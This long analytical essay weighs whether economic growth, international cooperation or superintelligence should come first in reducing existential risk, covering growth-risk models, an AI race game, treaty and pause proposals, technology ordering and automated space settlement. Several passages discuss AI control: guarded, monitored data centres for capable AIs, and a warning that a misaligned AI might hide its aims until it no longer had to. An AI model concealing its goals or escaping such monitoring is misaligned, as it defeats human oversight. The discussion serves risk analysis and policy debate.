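A is the level of technology, measured as the most that society could consume, and x is the share of that maximum it actually consumes. Society gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky products. In the main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. If society instead keeps consumption constant and puts the whole gain into safety, x halves and the hazard also halves (2 × ¼ = ½).

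Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume 2 percent growth in their simulation and suggest reading its first year as 1949. At first people consume everything they can, and the hazard rises by 2 percent a year. It peaks around 2049, when people are rich enough to start sacrificing consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose parameters that would produce a peak in that year, so it is not a forecast. Humanity's chance of long-run survival, counted from 2024, is about 65 percent, and an instant ten-year leap forward would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

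### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Faster growth helps in this model mainly because it shortens any dangerous stage of technology that humanity has to pass through. If the hazard during such a stage is 0.1 percent a year and the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 5 percent. Doubling the growth rate cuts the stage to 25 years and the risk to about 2.5 percent. A richer society is also willing to pay for safety sooner, which lowers the risk further.

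This works for state risk. For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard and halves the number of years, so the total hazard doesn't change. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard and doubles the total. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), a forum thread about Aschenbrenner's draft, the user riceissa compared the question to whether to walk or run in the rain. Running keeps you drier if the drops are falling, but makes no difference if they hang motionless.

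A good response from governments can make acceleration safer. Once society has begun to make sacrifices for safety, brief accelerations lower the total risk for any ζ below 5, with β at 2 and γ at 1.5. Before that, ζ must be below 1. The higher limit also requires that one safety measure can cover many risky experiments at once, as testing wastewater for new diseases does. Protective equipment doesn't qualify because every laboratory needs its own.

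Growth can also do harm if safety improves over time regardless of economic growth. In an example adapted from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard after t years is A ÷ (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and the divisor represents safety measures that improve at the same rate however fast technology advances. Humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving in the long run if A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, but no chance if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5.

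Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, thinks the model leaves out most of the problem. It treats safety policy as the decision of a single planner for the whole world. Such a planner would have no nuclear arsenals and would have prepared for COVID-19 after SARS. But governments build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and they may keep doing so however rich they become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting. Shulman's examples make such a failure look quite plausible for AI, which companies and countries are racing to develop.

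Thorstad has a different objection, that Aschenbrenner's first formula made the worst risks depend on consumption when they come from technology (described in *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Harris, 2023). The later version uses the level of technology instead, which largely answers the objection. But nobody has measured the shape of either formula. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer a hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that steady exponential growth adds the same amount to it every year. In August 2020, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* concluded that equally reasonable assumptions could overturn most of the model's implications. One implication it considered robust is that better-off people care more about preserving their future relative to consuming more today.

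The newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes the more modest claim that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, takes this as a reason to speed up. However, a passage it quotes from the paper says only that the safest rate is positive as long as any state risk exists, so that rate could still be lower than today's.

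### The problem of time scale

In Aschenbrenner's graphs, the hazard takes centuries to peak and fall. Riceissa pointed out that people who worry about AI usually think 20 to 100 years ahead, and that over the next 100 years the growth spurt only makes things worse. Another user, Alex HT, replied that different parameters would shorten the rise and fall to decades, but agreed that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the benefits of the spurt may never come.

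Moving the peak to 2049 doesn't solve this. In the 2024 simulation, only about 8 percent of future risk falls before the peak. The rest is spread over the following centuries, because in the long run the hazard falls by just 0.4 percent a year. Faster growth is therefore supposed to help mostly by reducing dangers that lie centuries away. If superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, it will either destroy humanity or change those dangers beyond recognition.

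Growth that speeds up everything equally would also fail to make the world richer by the time superintelligence arrives, because it would bring superintelligence forward too. Suppose superintelligence needs a level of technology that the world would reach in 2040, when the average income will be about 30 percent higher than today. If growth of every kind doubled in speed, superintelligence would arrive in 2033, when the average income would still be about 30 percent higher than today. Researchers would have seven fewer years to work on alignment. In exchange, humanity would avoid seven years of other dangers, which is a total risk of about 0.7 percent if the annual risk is 0.1 percent.

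Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, reached the opposite conclusion from Aschenbrenner. According to riceissa, he argues that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth would leave more time to reduce the risk. Alex HT answered that the resources people put into safety matter more than the time available, since a poor and reckless world might waste an extra decade.

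### Yudkowsky, Grace and Christiano

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that slower economic growth might be good news. He thought that safe AI would require a series of deep insights, each building on the ones before it, and ten times as many researchers cannot finish such a series ten times as fast. Unsafe AI could come from many teams trying different things at once and combining what works, and it would probably benefit more from computing power. A faster economy would supply more researchers and computers, which would help unsafe AI more than safe AI. Yudkowsky wondered whether a conscientious person should seize or avoid chances to speed up the economy, though he wasn't proposing that anyone sabotage it.

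The researcher Katja Grace replied that growth should have the opposite effect on research. If the population is steady, each person in a more productive economy gets more done in a lifetime. A safety researcher with better tools and fewer chores can carry a line of thought further before retiring and handing it over to a beginner, so for the researcher growth is more like slowing time down than speeding it up. This is a good point, but it helps only if superintelligence doesn't cut the career short. At 2 percent growth a researcher would be about 50 percent more productive after 20 years, but might still get less done before superintelligence arrived if the same growth brought it forward by ten years. Growth could also draw many more people into AI, and more of the work would then be done in parallel after all.

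Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected to how many assumptions Yudkowsky's argument needed. It holds only if the kind of AI is what matters most for the future, the relevant work is already under way, a theory of stable goals is the decisive problem, that theory depends on serial thinking, and growth noticeably changes how parallel the work is. Christiano put the chance that all of these are true at less than 1 percent. Even if they were, he guessed, a year in which the economy was 1 percent more productive would make the future only 0.002 percent worse. Given the low probability, the expected loss is about 0.00002 percent, and he thought a lower risk of war would outweigh it many times over.

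Yudkowsky answered that almost any prediction looks unlikely if someone splits it into enough parts, and that several of Christiano's parts overlapped. He also thought the size of the effect didn't matter, since he was asking only whether growth helped or hurt. This second answer is weaker, because if growth's effect through AI research is tiny, its effect on war could easily change whether growth helps or hurts overall.

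Christiano argued that growth speeds up most things people are trying to do, and speeds up accidents, natural disasters and ageing less. *The value of prosperity* (Christiano, 2013) applied this argument to a 1 percent rise in everyone's income, and acknowledged that some bad events are by-products of the same activity. Christiano was less enthusiastic in *How useful is "Progress"?* (2013), arguing that faster progress mostly makes humanity reach the same outcomes sooner. *On progress and prosperity* (Christiano, 2014) examined the popular argument that progress has made life better in the past and should therefore continue to do so. Past gains in living standards are real, but they came before any technology that could end progress altogether, except perhaps nuclear weapons.

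### When AI does part of the research

One of Christiano's objections is weaker now than when he made it. He doubted that a burst of productivity in 2013 would affect the crucial research, because most of that research probably lay in the future. Companies are now doing that research, so growth affects AI much more directly than it did then.

AI systems now do part of the research, which also changes how Yudkowsky's distinction between serial and parallel work applies. A company can run many copies of a system at once, which is parallel work, but each copy can also think faster than a person. Suppose an alignment problem requires 20 insights in a row, and each takes a researcher six months to find and colleagues one month to check. That takes 140 months. If AI finds each insight in a week, the series takes about 25 months, with 20 of them spent on human checking. More computing power would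 then hardly help unless people could trust machines to do the checking too.

The benefit that safety research gets from computing power therefore matters more than the number of people working on it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models safety research that competes with paying customers for the same computers. In the main version, a fixed share of the computers yields no more safety as their number grows, but becomes more valuable to customers, so growth tends to favour the customers. The two effects cancel out if the part of safety research that uses computing power scales with the square root of total computing power. The wealth effect could still favour safety if richer people value additional consumption less.

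### Growth in poor countries and at the frontier

How much growth speeds up AI depends on where it happens. A new road in Malawi does much less for AI than a new power station in Texas. *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?* lists policies that could bring human-level AI closer without being about AI, such as admitting more skilled immigrants, building cheaper housing around San Francisco and generating cheap energy. They would do so by helping places where companies already build advanced AI. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model such companies and find that more resources for each firm always bring the expected arrival of human-level AI forward. In their model, those resources can also raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on which side of a threshold the industry is on.

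Ending extreme poverty would add very little to that race. An extra dollar a day for each of the 811 million people below the poverty line would total about $300 billion a year, less than half a percent of world output, and they would spend most of it on food, housing and medicine. Someone who accepts everything Yudkowsky said about growth could still support this. It also avoids the problem of reaching superintelligence sooner but no richer, because the poorest people's incomes can rise without changing the date much.

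However, such growth probably does little to make superintelligence safer. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model represents the countries advanced enough to deploy dangerous technology, so a richer Malawi has no effect on safety spending in the model. Friedman's effect would also have to reach the voters and officials who oversee the AI companies, most of whom are already well off by world standards. Growth in poor countries may still make wars less likely, and it would let more people take part in decisions that will affect them. It is worthwhile for the people who escape poverty, but that is not a reason to delay superintelligence until they do.

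## The case for international cooperation first

A company's spending on safety achieves little if the company loses to a competitor that doesn't spend on it. Carl Shulman objects to the growth models on the grounds that governments keep building dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and his objection also applies to settlers on other planets. Many writers therefore treat space settlement and higher living standards as dependent on cooperation. They argue only that cooperation should come first, since rivals can build superintelligence without a treaty and rivalry probably brings it sooner.

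A team that fears losing the race to superintelligence has a reason to skimp on safety, and the winner may decide the future for everyone even if its machine does exactly what its makers want. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect a private company to build the first superintelligence, which would leave perhaps one to ten people in control. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), says nuclear weapons are of little use to a president who wants to become a dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would help in internal power struggles as well as in wars. Even the winner's fellow citizens therefore have reason to fear it.

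### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the fear of losing into a mathematical game in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number from 0 to µ with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Capability decides most races when µ is large, so a team can gain much more by cutting safety when µ is small.

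The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e ÷ µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The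 expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety.

Suppose µ and enmity (e) are both 1. Two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50 percent chance of disaster, while five teams would each choose 0.2, giving an 80 percent chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take no risk, but five still run a 60 percent risk of disaster.

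How much risk teams take also depends on what they know about each other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, so winning would be worth only 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so the second team has no reason to try.

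With µ still at 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column of the table, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table, but in other cases it can slightly lower it. This can happen when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut safety.

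These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that every precaution slows a team by the same amount, although some safety work also makes AI more useful. It also assumes that teams judge the danger correctly, but a team that underestimates the danger would cut safety further. The effects of enmity and a close race are easier to believe than the exact numbers.

In the same example, cooperation could double each team's chance of building a successful AI. With an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, each of the two teams has a 25 percent chance. If both kept a promise of complete safety, each would still win half the time, but without the disasters, so its chance would rise to 50 percent. But if one team kept the promise and the other secretly lowered its safety to 0.8, the cheat's chance would rise to about 54 percent. Each team would gain from the deal but gain more by secretly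 breaking it, so they need a way to check on each other.

In the model, knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous because teams are free to respond by cutting safety. Inspectors who could see each team's precautions and punish any team that dropped them would take away that freedom.

### What the main proposals would wait for

In most proposals, cooperation makes it possible to delay superintelligence until another condition is met, usually that people know how to build it safely.

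The shortest is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2025) launched in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. People who agree on so little else could probably sign only something short, but the Statement doesn't specify who decides when scientists agree, or whose public has to consent. If Americans were in favour and Indians against, both sides could claim that the text supported them.

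Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, and they want a treaty to prevent it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind the book, have drafted one. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms.

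Scher and colleagues don't specify exactly when the ban should end, but they suggest waiting for an alignment field with years of successes, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project that the whole world can monitor. They think this could take decades. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first.

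Yudkowsky and Soares hope to use the time to make some researchers more intelligent. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, compares today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell a real discovery from a false one. An AI clever enough to solve alignment for them would also be dangerous. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice their own mistakes, and they would start with ordinary human motives. Even a large number of them would need years or decades, so the AI race has to stop first. If the method is to alter embryos, the first researchers would also need twenty or thirty years to grow up and train.

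The treaty does not require enhanced researchers, and the page invites people who dislike the idea of enhancement to support a halt anyway. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one of its authors objected that enhanced people might race to superintelligence faster. A commenter replied that most of them would probably want to stop anyone who tried. Neither had evidence, but the objection has some merit because many of the people now racing are already unusually intelligent.

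A halt is also not the final goal for Yudkowsky and Soares. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds. Their case is weaker on the choice of remedy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that their book argues much more fully that the danger is real than that a treaty is the best response or must come now.

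The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, wants AI development to continue, but slowly. Its Plan A scenario, published in July 2026, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China find nearly all the world's AI chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause development at roughly the level of the best human experts. Guards and monitoring keep these systems inside the data centres, where they spend years working on alignment.

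Plan A sets a condition for each of its last two steps. People must be very certain that the AIs are fully aligned before giving them the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Building superintelligence also requires an alignment plan that will provably work for it. In the scenario, an intelligence explosion comes soon after the handover in 2040, but Alexander attributes that timing to storytelling and would wait until 2100 if the AIs said they needed that long. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment.

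AI companies would also have to publish how they train their models. *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this with three alternatives, including a ban on all large-scale AI research. Publication would keep the public well informed about safety, but it would also let a hidden project use any of the companies' algorithms.

In a passage from *The Precipice* reproduced in *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, Toby Ord argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom and that it lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid fatal mistakes. He therefore proposes three phases. Humanity should first reach existential security, which Ord, as quoted in *What is existential security?*, describes as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". Staying low matters because even a small constant risk adds up over the centuries. Then comes the long reflection, a period in which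 people who are no longer in immediate danger work out what kind of future would be best. Only after that should humanity set about achieving its potential, for example by expanding through the galaxy, which advocates of settling space first would begin much earlier.

Superintelligence's place in Ord's order is less clear. An aligned superintelligence might help provide existential security, and might shorten the reflection by answering hard questions quickly. But its makers have to give it some goals, and if it acts on them across the world, it may settle the questions that the reflection was meant to leave open. To build it early, people would need a way to keep those goals provisional. The alternative is to hold superintelligence back for as long as the reflection lasts.

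### How many have to agree

An agreement among a few laboratories would be the easiest to make. In the race model with no knowledge of capabilities and an enmity of 1, merging two of five teams lowers the risk from 80 to 75 percent, and merging all five removes the race. But the laboratories are in different countries, and Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That may be long enough to fix a known fault, but Kokotajlo expects alignment to take more than a year, even with the help of AI.

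If the United States and China both stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A deal between the two would therefore give much more time, but it would give the decade or more that Plan A and the treaty call for only if other countries joined or lacked the chips to compete. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check that it was doing so, without a global regulator. Countries outside the two superpowers would get access to AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Kokotajlo's model for this is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials coordinated constantly while Soviet spies stole atomic secrets.

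The treaty would give its two leading members more power over everyone else. According to MIRI's own summary of the draft, an executive council, initially the United States and China, would decide by unanimous vote. Members could impose sanctions on a country trying to build superintelligence or, as a last resort, launch targeted cyber or military attacks against it, even if it had never signed. The arrangement would have some of the powers of a world government on this one subject, but most countries would have no vote in its decisions.

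Ord's existential security is the most demanding, because it has to cover engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and last for centuries through changes of government. A set of separate treaties might be enough, but each would have to survive the kinds of rivalry that have ended other treaties. Someone might understandably conclude that only a world government could keep the risk low for so long.

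### Could the pact become a tyranny?

A body with the power to stop superintelligence everywhere could use that power for other purposes, including tyranny. A permanent tyranny might count as an existential disaster.

Progress in AI makes it harder to enforce a limit on computing without searching people's homes. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A limit of 16 H100 chips would have to fall to less than one chip after three years and to about a fifteenth of a chip after five, which is within reach of an ordinary home computer. Governments could avoid searching homes by stopping the research that improves the algorithms, but they would then have to track perhaps tens of thousands of researchers. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research and hope to keep the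 rules narrow.

They mainly reply that the alternative is worse. If a company builds superintelligence first and the system obeys it, a handful of people could gain power that nobody can take back. A treaty at least leaves time to create institutions that could stop them. They also point out that the United States inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research without having become a dictatorship. The comparison is fair up to a point, but far more people need computers for their work than need uranium.

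The reply is convincing only to readers who think superintelligence is fairly close. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, worry more about people using it for terrorism, cyberwarfare or exploitation. In a passage that a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten, they argue that the best protection against such misuse is to spread power and resources widely, whereas defending against superintelligence concentrates them. They doubt that a compromise would work. If they are right about AI, the treaty would create a dangerous concentration of power to prevent a superintelligence that wasn't close.

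Some safeguards would help in either case. The draft treaty has a review every three years and lets a country leave with 12 months' notice, though the others may take steps to keep it from pursuing superintelligence. Two rival governments that can veto each other's decisions are also less likely than a single world government to oppress other countries. The veto protects their own citizens less, since neither government has much reason to object when the other spies on its own people.

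### A careful leader or a fragile pact

Someone who distrusts treaties may prefer one careful country or company to stay far enough ahead to be able to slow down. The race model gives this view some support, because when capabilities are public, the leader takes no risk if its lead is at least e. But large leads are rare in a crowded race. With µ at 1, the average lead is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. The leader also takes more risk as a rival catches up.

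Kokotajlo thinks a lead could help bring about a pact. Chinese companies build largely on American progress, so he would have the United States regulate its own companies first, which would also slow China, and then invite China to match the rules. In the scenario, China accepts partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. A leader that keeps racing to protect its lead gives up this opportunity, and the rest of the world still has to trust its intentions.

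Pacts do break down, and a broken one could leave things worse than before. Kokotajlo expects that if countries kept building chips during a pause, a renewed race would have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Critics compare the stored chips to dry tinder. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, says Plan A would address this by building China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to stop its rival from seizing them. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if this destruction is reliable.

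Whether a pact is worth the risk depends on how likely it is to last. Suppose that a careful leader has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, that a lasting pact would lower this to 10 percent, and that a broken one would raise it to 50 percent. The pact is safer than no pact if it has a better than even chance of lasting. If destroying the chips worked and a broken pact left the risk at 30 percent, even a pact that was very unlikely to last would be worth trying.

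How long an agreement has to last also matters. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. The AI Futures Project expects about 1.5 percent of chips to escape detection, and calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers to use the pause to build better AI that can help with alignment. It would favour a complete halt, which it calls Plan S, if the deal were stable and more capable AI didn't help much with safety. MIRI's researchers think early human-level AI may be neither trustworthy nor able to solve alignment quickly, so they would accept a longer wait and the greater risk that the treaty fails.

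### Could AI supply the cooperation it needs?

If AI can make people better at cooperating, it may be a mistake to wait until they learn to do so on their own. In Plan A, AI forecasters advise voters and politicians, and show convincingly which policies would work and which would end in disaster. AIs from different countries watch one another for signs of trouble. Once people are certain the AIs are fully aligned, the AIs take control of the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. They might also negotiate between the values of different countries in ways people couldn't follow.

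Having an aligned AI enforce the pact could make it less fragile, because it would no longer depend on who wins the next election. But the AI has to be aligned first, and in Plan A the United States and China reach their agreement before building the AIs that do most of this work. Without an agreement, the companies that build the AI advisers are still racing, and they get ahead by cutting safety.

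Governments would also need a reason to believe the advice. China is unlikely to trust an American AI that recommends Chinese concessions, even if the recommendation is honest. Letting both countries inspect how companies train the systems would help, but Kokotajlo warns that a clever, misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer had to. He also points out that faster machines don't make people think faster, so officials may need years to get used to advice that an AI produces in an afternoon.

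Less capable AI avoids some of these difficulties. People can come to trust a forecasting tool through its record of correct predictions, and two governments can test chip-monitoring equipment together before either relies on it. Neither tool requires superintelligence, so people who want cooperation first can support developing such tools quickly while trying to slow the most capable systems.

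## The case for building superintelligence first

People who want superintelligence first expect it to bring space settlement, higher living standards and cooperation closer. Governments that expect AI to help them agree on a treaty are counting on it for only the last of these. Supporters of superintelligence first also argue that if several dangerous technologies are coming, the one that can protect people from the others should arrive before them.

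### Bostrom's preferred order of arrival

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom used the example of advanced nanotechnology, which would let people build objects atom by atom, including medicines, faster computers and weapons that might end humanity. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive it without a superintelligence's help and then survive superintelligence as well. If superintelligence comes first and is aligned, it can help them avoid the dangers of nanotechnology.

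Suppose that nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity if people face it without superintelligence, and that superintelligence itself has a 20 percent chance. Suppose also that an aligned superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1 percent. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then 72 percent if nanotechnology comes first (0.9 × 0.8) and about 79 percent if superintelligence comes first (0.8 × 0.99).

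In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added that a superintelligence could counter most asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. It would also cause fewer accidents with new technologies than people would, because it would make fewer mistakes and know better when to take precautions. He considered the natural dangers small over the period that matters, so most of the benefit would come from protection against human inventions.

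The example assumes that both technologies will arrive, since the order wouldn't matter if nanotechnology turned out to be impossible. The example also assumes that nanotechnology wouldn't make superintelligence safer. That seems right, and nanotechnology might even make things worse, because Bostrom expected it to produce very powerful computers, which could help a careless team build superintelligence.

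The most doubtful assumption is that superintelligence is equally dangerous in either order. If nanotechnology came first, researchers might have more years to work on alignment. If those years cut superintelligence's risk from 20 percent to less than 12, building nanotechnology first would be safer.

The best order is less obvious for technologies that might make superintelligence safer. Bostrom considered whole brain emulation, copying a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Emulations might inherit human values, and people would understand their abilities better than those of an unfamiliar AI. But *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, lists several drawbacks. Emulation research might produce a dangerous brain-like AI instead. Even if it succeeded, humanity might face a second transition when AI overtook the emulations.

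The milestones are not much like nanotechnology either. Reliable cooperation would lower the risk from superintelligence by making a reckless race less likely, which by Bostrom's own reasoning is a case for having cooperation first. Bostrom did favour collaboration between projects. It is less clear whether a Mars settlement should come first, because it would do little against a hostile superintelligence but might save some people from an accident with nanotechnology. If Deudney is right that a space industry would let people aim asteroids at Earth, that is also some reason to have superintelligence before that industry.

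### Order and speed

Bostrom concluded in a 2003 paper that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, "as soon as possible". The argument for building superintelligence before nanotechnology doesn't support building it as soon as possible. If superintelligence would arrive in 2040 and nanotechnology in 2050, delaying both by 20 years would keep them in the order Bostrom prefers and give alignment researchers 20 more years. It would also mean 20 more years of state risks such as nuclear war.

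By 2014 he was warier of speed, and thought that faster computer hardware was probably bad from an impersonal point of view. It would bring superintelligence sooner and let people build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. Takeoff would probably be faster too, because the AI would have plenty of spare hardware. Small projects, which may be less careful, would have a better chance of building it first.

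A person-affecting view is more favourable to speed, because many people alive today will die without new medicine. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing calculates how long a delay would be in their interest. *Superintelligence 27* adds that they should become more cautious once they have a fair chance of living much longer, since they would then lose more in a catastrophe.

The post also includes an objection to Bostrom's caution from Kenzi Amodei, who argues that hostile AI spreading through space would not explain the empty sky. So if something usually stops civilisations at about our stage, it is probably a danger that comes before AI. The years before superintelligence would then be riskier than Bostrom thinks, which would be a reason to hurry, unless the sky is empty because life or intelligence rarely begins.

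### Space settlement by machines

Settling space is slow and expensive partly because people have to do the work. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how quickly it could happen if machines did everything, and what it would take to send probes to every reachable galaxy. The paper assumes that humanity will eventually have AI and self-copying machines, and that any task can be automated.

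The machines would first take Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the sun. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and use a tenth of the power to throw material into space. Turning the material into collectors and moving them into orbit would take five years. The new collectors would beam power back to Mercury, which would speed up the mining. The mining rate would grow exponentially, so dismantling the planet would take about 31 years, with most of the material leaving in the last four.

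The collectors then power electromagnetic launchers. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can copy itself and build factories from the materials it finds on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg thought 30 grams was a reasonable weight for it, and took 500 tonnes as an upper limit. Nearly all the rest of a rocket probe is fuel for slowing down. With a 30-gram replicator, the figures are:

| How the probe slows down | Probe mass | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Energy for all launches | Time to collect the energy | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
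|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 1.1 × 10^29 joules | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.4 × 10^30 joules | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10^29 joules | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 9.1 × 10^28 joules | 24 minutes | 754 years |

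Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which is useful only for the most distant galaxies. In *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, Beren (2026) still accepts that such probes are feasible under current physics and asks what they would do on arrival.

The rockets are a weak point. The mass a probe needs at launch is

starting mass = replicator mass × e^(artanh(v) ÷ u)

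where v is the probe's speed and u is the speed of the rocket's exhaust, both as fractions of the speed of light. For fission, v is 0.5 and u is about 0.04, so every gram that arrives requires about a tonne at launch. Halving the exhaust speed would square that ratio. Each probe would then weigh about 32 million tonnes, and collecting the energy would take about 50 years instead of 30 minutes. That is still quick, but the probes would need more than 2,000 times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury to contain.

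*Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass* raises the same worry, that fuel efficiency may determine whether colonising space is affordable. Sandberg discussed possible solutions with Muehlhauser (2014) in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*. A magnetic sail, which brakes by deflecting charged particles, might slow a probe from 99 percent of light speed to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries, without large amounts of fuel.

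Building a town on Mars doesn't require dismantling a planet, but machines that can do that in 31 years can presumably build the town too. However, the calculation assumes full automation, so it doesn't show that only a superintelligence could provide such automation. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that something less than general intelligence might be enough for mining and engineering in space, since many animals build elaborate structures without it. He and Armstrong also mention a possible path, in the order Garrett would like, where a civilisation settles its solar system first, becomes much harder to destroy, and only then masters the risky technologies.

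### Living standards after powerful AI

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made an early case that AI could raise living standards in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of an AI system, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicted that they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, and might double the human lifespan to 150.

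Amodei reasoned that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, sometimes decades later than they could have. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. This suggests that talent is scarce, and Amodei thought that much more of it could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. But cells still take time to grow, and clinical trials take years. He was very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one, and Lockwood, who annotated Amodei's essay, agreed completely.

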